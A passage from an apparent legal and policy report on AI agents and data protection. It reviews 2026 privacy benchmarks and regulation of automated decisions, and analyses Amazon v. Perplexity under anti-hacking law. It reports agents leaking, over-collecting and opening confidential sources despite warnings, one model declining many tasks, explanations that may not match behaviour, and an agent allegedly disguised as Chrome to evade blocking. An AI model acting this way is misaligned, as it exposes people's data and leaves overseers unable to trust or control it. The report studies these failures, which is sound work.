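These percentages are much too high to be estimates of everyday leakage, because the researchers reworded the instructions to invite oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks in which another agent had leaked data. The comparisons are more informative. All six combinations completed nearly every task, yet some leaked almost three times as often as others, so a buyer who looks only at capability learns little about how often an agent will leak data. With the same model, changing the framework also shifted the leak rate by several percentage points, so an employer's choice of the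 software around the model affects privacy too.

Agents were best at protecting obviously sensitive data. Averaged over the 12 combinations, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke the GDPR's general rules, such as the need for a lawful basis, more often than its rule on special category data. Part of the gap may reflect looser norms about sharing some kinds of data, since the human annotator questioned the labels on some facts, including preferences. But an agent that protects only obviously sensitive data will fail to protect preferences that reveal something about health, such as a request for a wheelchair-accessible room.

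Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found a similar split when they tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with messages, a calendar, a to-do list and other apps. Twelve of the agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 gave recipients everything they needed in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 96.6% and 98.3%. An agent can also have a low leak rate because it declines tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it declined 41.9% and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made trial agents leak, and they advise reading the results as a ranking, not as a measure of risk in use.

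Their most detailed example also depends heavily on an unstated norm. A user told the agent that Nora had asked for a status update, and asked it to check the to-do list and send her "the remaining". Opus 4.7 sent all twelve items, including those about the vet, the plumber and the dry cleaner. The scoring counted four of the twelve as leaks. Because the user had more or less asked for the list, a human assistant in a hurry might have done the same, though a good one would have questioned whether Nora needed to know about the vet.

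### What agents collect

An agent can also collect more data than it needs without sharing it. Even then, the controller may have breached the minimisation principle, and the surplus data is available to any later step or to an attacker who gains control of the agent. Guo and colleagues could not measure this excess collection because they placed the protected facts in documents that the agent would naturally read for its task.

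In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) directly measured what data agents collect. For each of 1,182 invented cases, they wrote down in advance the minimum data needed to complete the task, leaving out anything that was only useful for confirmation or context. They also made sure that the agent could do the task without collecting more. In one case, the agent needs two of a patient's blood test results. It can request those two fields, or type an asterisk and receive the whole record, including her national identity number and home address.

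All ten models collected more data than they needed, in 6.8% (Llama 3.2 3B) to 52.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) of cases. Llama's rate was low partly because it often failed, completing only 54% of the tasks. Models that completed more tasks also tended to collect more data. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected in only 20.6% of cases, so a high completion rate does not require that much over-collection.

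After each task, the researchers removed the agent's tools and asked it a question aimed at a particular sensitive fact. Among the models that collected a substantial amount of data, GPT-5.1 withheld the sensitive fact most often, but it did so in only 18.5% of the cases in which it had over-collected. In the rest, it revealed the fact either in its original answer or in its reply to the question. Few people would ask such a pointed question in normal use, so this result measures how easily agents reveal the data rather than how often they do.

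*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents open a confidential source when they could get the same information without it. For example, an agent booking a ride after a flight can find the arrival terminal by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page, or opening the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details. Across 55 such tasks, five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) opened the confidential source in an average of 30% of the runs that counted.

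When the agent could not reach the user, the average rose to 45%, even though the public source still had the answer. Telling the agent the matter was urgent made no detectable difference. The rise complicates efforts to reduce interruptions, because an agent working overnight with nobody to ask is most likely to open a private account it does not need.

### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent sent another agent a patient's complete medical record just to have an appointment verified. The appointment confirmation it then wrote was unobjectionable, so anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the disclosure.

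The researchers tested this arrangement with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and collected 4,979 usable runs from five models. The final output leaked sensitive data in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But unnecessary sensitive data also appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, and in the agents' shared memory in 46.7%. Overall, 68.9% of runs had a leak in at least one of these three places. A company that inspected only the final output would have missed about three-fifths of those runs.

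Whether an internal message is a leak depends on who runs the second agent. If both agents run on the hospital's own machines, no outsider has received the record, and the fault is closer to over-collection, because the second agent got more than it needed. If another company runs the second agent, the hospital has disclosed a medical record and needs a legal justification. El Yagoubi and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases. The models they tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now, so the exact rates are unreliable. However, the frameworks they reviewed had no built-in checks on internal messages comparable to those on final outputs, and using a newer model does not add them.

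### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model can describe a privacy norm correctly and then break it. *PrivacyFlow* cites earlier research in which models disclosed sensitive information despite showing that they understood the boundaries. In the *PrivacyPeek* experiment, some of the sensitive material carried a confidentiality warning. GPT-5.1 noted the warning in its reasoning and collected the material anyway. Five of the ten models disclosed sensitive facts more often in the cases with warnings than in those without, but the two groups contained different cases, so the warning may not have been the cause. A model's high score on a supplier's privacy quiz is therefore weak evidence of how the supplier's agent will behave.

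Instructions can narrow the gap, but the results vary widely:

| Instruction to the agent | Tested by | Outcome measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice on privacy | Wang and Zhang | Leaks, average of five models | 46.8% | 43.0% |
| Prefer the least intrusive source | Biéchy and colleagues | Use of a confidential source | 30% | About 29% |
| The same, with a sensitivity label on each source | Biéchy and colleagues | Use of a confidential source | 30% | About 15% |
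| A "category-aware" privacy instruction | Zhang and colleagues | Over-collection by GPT-5.1 | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Name the recipient and the norms that apply before writing | Goel and Gurevych | Leaks in attempted tasks, average of three models | 51.7% | 16.2% |

The experiments used different models and tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, general advice helped least, and the large improvements came when the agent had something concrete to check, such as a label or a named recipient. Biéchy and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they varied the instruction and the labels separately while keeping everything else the same. Labels alone reduced the use of confidential sources by about 7 percentage points, the instruction alone by about 1, and the two together by about 15.

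In Goel and Gurevych's experiment, better privacy did not make the agents less useful. When the agents named the recipient first, the share of scenarios in which they included everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Thinking about who will read a message probably helps agents both protect privacy and include what the reader needs.

This partly supports the AEPD's position that minimisation depends on design and instructions, but an agent that opens a private account unnecessarily in about one in seven tasks still has a problem with minimisation. An instruction also works only if the model follows it, unlike a control that keeps the data away from the model.

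### How a small risk adds up

The published rates come from tests designed to provoke failure, so nobody knows how often agents disclose too much in ordinary use. But even a low rate would matter over many tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a wrongful disclosure in 2% of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful disclosure in 50 tasks is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). An agent that manages a busy mailbox could reach 50 tasks within a day or two.

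Repeated runs in the *AgentCIScope* test show why treating leaks as independent is a strong assumption. Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked data in 32.5% of tasks on the first run. If every run of every task had carried that same risk independently, about 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs, but only 46.0% did. The risk evidently varies by task, with some tasks leading to leaks repeatedly and others seldom.

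The 64% is therefore a fair estimate for someone whose 50 tasks are all different, but not for someone whose agent writes the same weekly report 50 times. In the extreme case, one such report in 50 would leak every time and the others never would, so most people would have no leaks and a few would have one every week for a year. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't leak data, and a controller would do better to test many kinds of task and run each several times.

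### What the tests leave out

The people and records in these 2026 tests are invented. Real users have habits and relationships that change what is appropriate. For example, one person wants her sister to know about a hospital appointment and another does not. A scenario with a fixed list of protected facts cannot represent this, and norms also differ between countries and workplaces. Language models did much of the scoring. Guo and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with a human on 92% of a sample of 50 tasks, which is good, but small differences between agents could still be scoring errors.

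The tests also go out of date quickly. Guo and colleagues used some of the leading models of September 2026, and developers have released newer ones since. *PrivacyPeek* and *AgentLeak*, the main evidence on over-collection and internal messages, used even older models. Newer models might do better, but completing tasks is linked to collecting too much data, which is some reason not to assume they will.

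The largest omission in these experiments is what happens to data over time. In a mid-2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that applies a single privacy policy to every place where an agent handles data. *AgentCIScope*, which followed in October, covers 11 applications and seven privacy laws, but only one agent at a time. Goel and Gurevych left long-term memory out of their study. None of the experiments described here tested whether an agent stops using a fact after someone has asked for it to be deleted. A controller could test this by saving an invented client's details, deleting them, and then giving the agent a task in which they would be useful.

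## When is an agent's action a regulated automated decision?

The general rules on purpose, minimisation and retention cover everything an agent does with personal data. Further rules apply to actions that decide something important about a person, such as whether she gets a job or a loan. The European and US versions differ mainly on how serious the outcome must be and how much a human must contribute before a decision stops counting as automated.

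### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so a controller needs an exception to make such a decision, even if nobody objects.

A decision has a legal effect if, for example, it ends a contract or refuses a state benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018 ask whether a decision considerably changes someone's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something.

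Booking a hotel normally falls short of this threshold. The travel agent in the Spanish regulator's example chooses a room without human help, but which Lyon hotel the employee sleeps in for two nights makes little difference to their life. On a strict reading, the contract created by a booking is a legal effect, but on a business trip it usually binds the employer, and a private traveller who asked for a room has got the contract she wanted. An agent acting for a booking platform could be more of a problem if it predicted that a traveller would damage rooms and closed her account, because that would shut her out of much of the market.

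Article 22 has three exceptions. A controller may use a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests;
- she has given explicit consent.

The contract exception applies only where the automated decision is necessary, which is a strict test. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, but an employer with 40 could read them. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let controllers use the exception even where a human could have made the decision. Explicit consent is no easier to rely on in recruitment than in employment.

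A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses special category data, it also needs the person's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. The person is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract of €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the controller must explain which of her data it used and how. Handing over a formula does not satisfy that duty, and handing over an agent's full log of prompts and tool calls presumably would not either.

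### When an earlier score is the decision

Organisations often divide a decision between software that assesses a person and a human who acts on the assessment. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

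The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the credit agency would not owe one if it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one without knowing how the score was calculated.

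Suppose a retailer's agent reads 400 job applications, scores each one and shows a recruiter the best 20, of whom she interviews five. No human looked at the other 380 applications, so those rejections are automated decisions on any ordinary reading of Article 22. *SCHUFA* matters for the 20 she sees. If she simply interviews the five with the highest scores, the agent has in effect decided about all 400. If she reads the applications and regularly departs from the ranking, the decision is probably hers. The court did not specify how often a human must depart from the score, and a court could treat recruitment differently from credit, though the gap in protection would be much the same.

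The judgment also affects who needs an exception. SCHUFA was a controller in its own right. A recruitment company that sells scores from its own database could therefore be making automated decisions, even though it never hires anyone. If it runs the agent only as the retailer's processor, the retailer is responsible for both the score and the interview list.

An agent can also eliminate candidates before it scores them. It might skip a CV in an unusual file format, or run a search that excludes everyone without a particular job title. A recruiter who checks the 20 applications on her screen will not find these mistakes, and a log that records only the final ranking will not show them either.

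### What makes human review meaningful

A company cannot escape Article 22 by having someone click "Approve". Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the staff knew or how they had assessed the drivers.

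Authority and competence may still not be enough, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could see each image and could ignore the suggestion. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

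Wilson and colleagues found something similar in recruitment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones, but when simulated recommendations favoured one group, they favoured it up to 90% of the time. Nobody's job depended on these choices. A recruiter who will have to work with the new colleague might take more care, but might also have much less time.

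Perhaps the simplest test of a review is how much time the reviewer has for each decision. A recruiter with two hours for 400 applications has 18 seconds for each, even if her job description gives her authority to overrule the agent. The group-chat experiment on consent prompts suggests that having a person approve every step is not a solution either.

A reviewer's override rate is some evidence of how carefully she reviews, but it is ambiguous. She may never disagree because she is inattentive or because the agent is good, and frequent disagreement may mean she is rejecting sound advice. An employer could learn more by inserting a few cases with known errors and counting how many she catches. It could also have her form a view of an application before she sees its score. A recruiter who is there mainly to take the blame protects nobody, and the AEPD lists shifting all responsibility onto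 the user or a human supervisor among the threats from agents, alongside automation bias.

### The United Kingdom

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* loosened the UK's rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy, described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

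A solely automated decision is now one with "no meaningful human involvement". When an organisation judges whether involvement is meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. An organisation may generally make significant automated decisions on any lawful basis except the new "recognised" legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result.

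A British retailer could therefore rely on its legitimate interests to let an agent reject applicants, if it offers these safeguards, whereas a French retailer would need one of the three exceptions. But the British rules remain strict for decisions based even partly on special category data, which generally need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. CVs often include such data. For example, an applicant may explain a two-year gap by mentioning cancer treatment, or list a post in a trade union. If the agent weighs this information in its score, the retailer is subject to rules close to the old law.

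The ICO sets out its interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that it published for consultation on 31 March. According to the law firm Wiggin, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. A filter that an agent applies halfway through a task might therefore count as a decision. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

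According to a commentary in the legal directory Chambers, an employer can either admit that the process is automated and apply the safeguards, or redesign it so that people have real input. The first may be the more honest choice for a company with thousands of applicants. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* into account, but it does not bind them, so an employer that relies heavily on a score has less certainty in the UK than in the EU.

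### California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's, which start the same day. The California rules cover only businesses subject to the state's Consumer Privacy Act, such as those with more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue. The rules apply when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making about providing or denying financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

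The rules do not apply to a business's decision if a human is sufficiently involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The rules therefore cover the 380 rejections by the retailer's agent that the recruiter never saw, but not her choice among the other 20, provided she meets these requirements.

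A covered business must give notice before it uses the technology, including what role, if any, a human plays. People can ask how the system processed their information and what it produced. The business must also let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer need not offer either choice if it uses the technology solely to assess ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant may still be entitled to an explanation.

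### Colorado has replaced its law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm says a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law beyond its start date of 1 January 2027.

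The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is narrower than the old one but in one respect broader than California's rules, because it can cover a system even when a human makes the decision. The law applies whenever the system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The listed examples include ranking and scoring. The retailer's agent would be covered even if the recruiter studied all 400 applications, as long as its ranking affected whom she chose.

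The statute covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. It excludes low-stakes processes such as routine scheduling, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. The exclusion for summarising tools may be hard to apply to agents built on language models. For example, a summary of 20 CVs that describes one applicant as "an outstanding match" contains a recommendation, even if nobody asked for a score.

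The statute also excludes general-purpose chat software if its terms of use prohibit using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for that purpose. An employer that sets up such a chatbot to screen applicants loses the exclusion.

Deployers must post a notice that they use the technology. If the outcome is adverse, they have 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute defines that review more fully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must:

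- have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

Of these, it will be hardest to prove that the reviewer does not default to the output, given the research on automation bias. Listing the principal factors behind a language model's ranking is also difficult. The model can write a plausible explanation, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not be what shaped its behaviour.

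Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for adopting them. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that the August draft set detailed standards for material influence and human review, and extended obligations to "midstream" developers, who come between the original developer and the deployer.

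A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the draft goes beyond the statute, including in its presumption about when software has influenced a decision. He asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. His request for more time has some merit, because a company that must train reviewers by January cannot yet be sure what the training has to cover.

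### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products, whether or not they process personal data. Most agents meet its definition of an AI system, but the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing people's creditworthiness. Unlike the test in Article 22, this classification does not depend on whether a human makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people, as an agent that ranks applicants normally does.

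Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use, a test that is hard to apply to an agent that can do almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, an office agent whose terms forbid use in recruitment would still count as high-risk if its supplier advertised a feature that sorts CVs.

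The Act divides most duties between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, make it accurate and robust, document it, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. It must also give deployers instructions that explain the system's limitations. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand it, notice anomalies, remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

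The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system at work, and a deployer must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also evaluate the effect on fundamental rights. Private employers that use AI in hiring have no such duty, and Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this omission.

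A deployer can become a provider without building anything. If the retailer configures a general office agent that is not high-risk to screen applicants, it changes the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must then help the retailer with documentation, known failures and technical access for testing. The supplier does not have this duty if it had clearly specified that customers should not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the retailer would have all the provider's duties but little information about the model inside its agent.

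These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment EU legislators adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Many agents may not stay exempt for long, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, which could count as such a change.

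Other parts of the Act already apply. The Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job interviews. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. An AI travel agent that phones a hotel in a convincing human voice would have to identify itself as software, even though the booking is not a regulated decision.

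### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly. It assumes that someone can define a system before release, that the system's risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a clear role. But an agent may acquire new tools, work in unfamiliar settings and interact with other agents. Their paper first appeared in March 2026, and they later revised it to cover the amendments.

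They give accuracy as an example. One can check an image classifier against labelled pictures, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single allocation is correct. Robustness suits agents better because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. In practice, though, the Act treats robustness mostly as resistance to technical faults, with backup systems as the typical remedy. That approach does not fit an agent that pursues its goal by means nobody intended, because no technical fault has occurred.

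Human oversight has a similar weakness. A stop button is useful if someone knows when to press it, and a shutdown rule works only for events its designer anticipated. An action can be reversed only if the earlier state can be restored. An employer can withdraw a rejection letter the same afternoon, but cannot easily restore the opportunity if the applicant has since accepted another job. Close supervision also takes time, which agents are usually meant to save.

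The paper's sharpest criticism is that deployers have the lighter duties, although they choose the agent's tools and permissions and so may have the most control over what it does. Gardhouse and colleagues even argue that providers must design oversight measures but deployers need not carry them out. This seems too strong, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures. Article 26 also refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing" them. A court could easily conclude that the Act requires deployers to implement the measures the provider specifies, though this duty would be limited if the provider specified little.

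The criticism is more persuasive for agents whose tasks change from day to day than for one that screens applications. An employer can define the screening task in advance, test the agent on old applications and check the results for different groups. The GDPR also fills part of the gap, because it makes the employer responsible as controller whatever the provider's instructions contain. For now, the GDPR has to fill nearly all of the gap, because the high-risk duties don't apply for another year.

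### Four actions compared

The table assumes that each organisation falls within the general scope of the relevant law. In the second row, the recruiter reads every application and makes her own decision.

| The agent's action | GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR | California, from 1 January 2027 | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | EU AI Act high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
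| Books a hotel for a business trip | Normally outside, as the effect is minor | Normally outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Ranks job applicants for a recruiter | Outside, unless the ranking decides in practice | Outside if her involvement is meaningful | Outside if she meets the three-part test | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome | Covered |
| Rejects job applicants with no human review | Prohibited without an exception; safeguards required | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for special category data | Notice and access; opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | Notice, explanation, correction, and human review where commercially reasonable | Covered |
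| Refuses a consumer loan with no human review | Prohibited without an exception; safeguards required | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for special category data | Lending is covered, but data under federal financial privacy law is exempt | As for job applicants; federal credit notices can satisfy the notice duties | Covered, with a fundamental rights assessment |

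## Does a user's permission let an agent use another company's website?

Booking a hotel or buying a kettle is rarely a regulated decision, but an agent usually has to do it on another company's website. The user may have an account there and allow the agent to use it, while the website's owner wants to keep agents out. In the United States, the main law on such conflicts is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, an anti-hacking statute that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue.

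On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to an AI agent. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's commentary in WSGR Data Advisor, says this was the first such ruling by a federal appeals court. The court sided with Perplexity, the agent's developer, because it held that Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computers. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal.

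### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's browser, Comet, works much like Google Chrome but has an optional agent called the Assistant. The judges thought the clearest description of it came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity together with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), Comet has three parts:

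- an ordinary web browser on the user's computer;
- the Assistant, which works only inside that browser;
- Perplexity's AI systems, which run on the company's own servers.

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request, sometimes along with relevant browsing history. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers themselves. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which then requests the next page.

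If she logs in, her password stays on her device. Amazon recognises her on later visits by a cookie stored in the browser, as it would with Chrome. EFF adds that Comet does not access her past purchases or full card number unless a page she or the Assistant has opened displays them. But an agent that has to reorder last month's coffee will open her order history, and a screenshot of it may go to Perplexity. The page may also show the names and addresses of people she has sent gifts to.

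### The dispute over identification

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. After the release, Amazon repeated this, tried to block the Assistant by technical means, and sent a formal demand to stop. It sued in November 2025.

According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to identify the agent. A browser sends each website a user-agent string, a short text that names the software making the request. With a distinctive string, Amazon could have detected when the Assistant was active and blocked it. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports that Amazon alleges Comet instead identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

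### The March injunction and Power Ventures

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). Chesney considered the question close, but found that Perplexity probably had permission from users, but not from Amazon, to enter the users' accounts.

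She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's updates from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and used the data to send messages promoting its own site. It carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own. It compared Facebook to a bank, which can ban a visitor who turns up with a shotgun even if a customer has lent him the key to her safe deposit box.

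If that case governed AI agents, a website could exclude any of them by sending a letter. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, filed a brief urging the appeals court to let websites keep that power. In its announcement of the brief, the Alliance says that ordinary users cannot "pass along" their access to password-protected areas to a third party that the owner has told to stay out.

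The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Perplexity did not look likely to win at the June hearing, where the judges seemed sceptical of its arguments. But one judge also worried about the unintended consequences of upholding the order, according to Riley (2026) in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*.

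To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, that it did so without authorisation or went beyond what it had, that it obtained information, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. Judge Chesney had concentrated on authorisation. The three appeal judges stopped at access, and reasoned as follows:

1. To access a computer means to enter it, or to enter a part of it such as a folder or database. The Supreme Court gave the word this meaning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
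2. Perplexity's servers do not enter Amazon's computers, because they communicate only with the user's computer.
3. The Assistant cannot be the one that enters. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is a tool "however advanced" it is.
4. The user is the one who enters, with the Assistant's help. Receiving her screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entry by Perplexity.
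5. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts resolve any real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading would stretch the statute far beyond hacking, and could make criminals of users for helping Perplexity get in.

The fourth step is the most disputable. The Assistant could be Perplexity's tool as well as the user's, and "whoever" includes companies, so Perplexity could in principle have used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. The user decides she wants a kettle, but Perplexity's servers work out how to get to one. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than a passive browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges did not choose between these comparisons.

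Earlier cases offered only partial guidance. In *Power Ventures*, the court focused mainly on authorisation and assumed, with little discussion, that the company had accessed Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court found no access by a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the judges found the similar route of the data decisive, because in both cases the company's servers had no direct contact with the website.

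Amazon also sued under California's computer crime statute, which defines access more broadly. Under that statute, to "instruct" a computer or "cause input to" it counts as access, and the statute also covers someone who causes unauthorised access. Perplexity's instructions seem to cause input to Amazon's computers, although they pass through the user's browser. The court answered that the statute applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user. The court dealt only briefly with this argument, which is Amazon's better one because two parties can cause the same event.

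Judges in California's wiretap cases have asked a similar question and sometimes reached the opposite result. In *Ambriz*, the court treated Google as a third party at that stage of the case because it was able to use customers' calls for its own purposes. Under the CFAA, it did not matter that Perplexity received screenshots. Wiretap law protects conversations, while the CFAA protects computers from unauthorized access, so a developer could merely supply a tool under the CFAA and still be a third party under wiretap law.

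The court found that Amazon would probably lose on access, and it also rejected Amazon's other grounds for an injunction. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The judges thought this harm rather abstract, because shoppers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant. They found the evidence of a security risk limited, and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

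### Since the ruling

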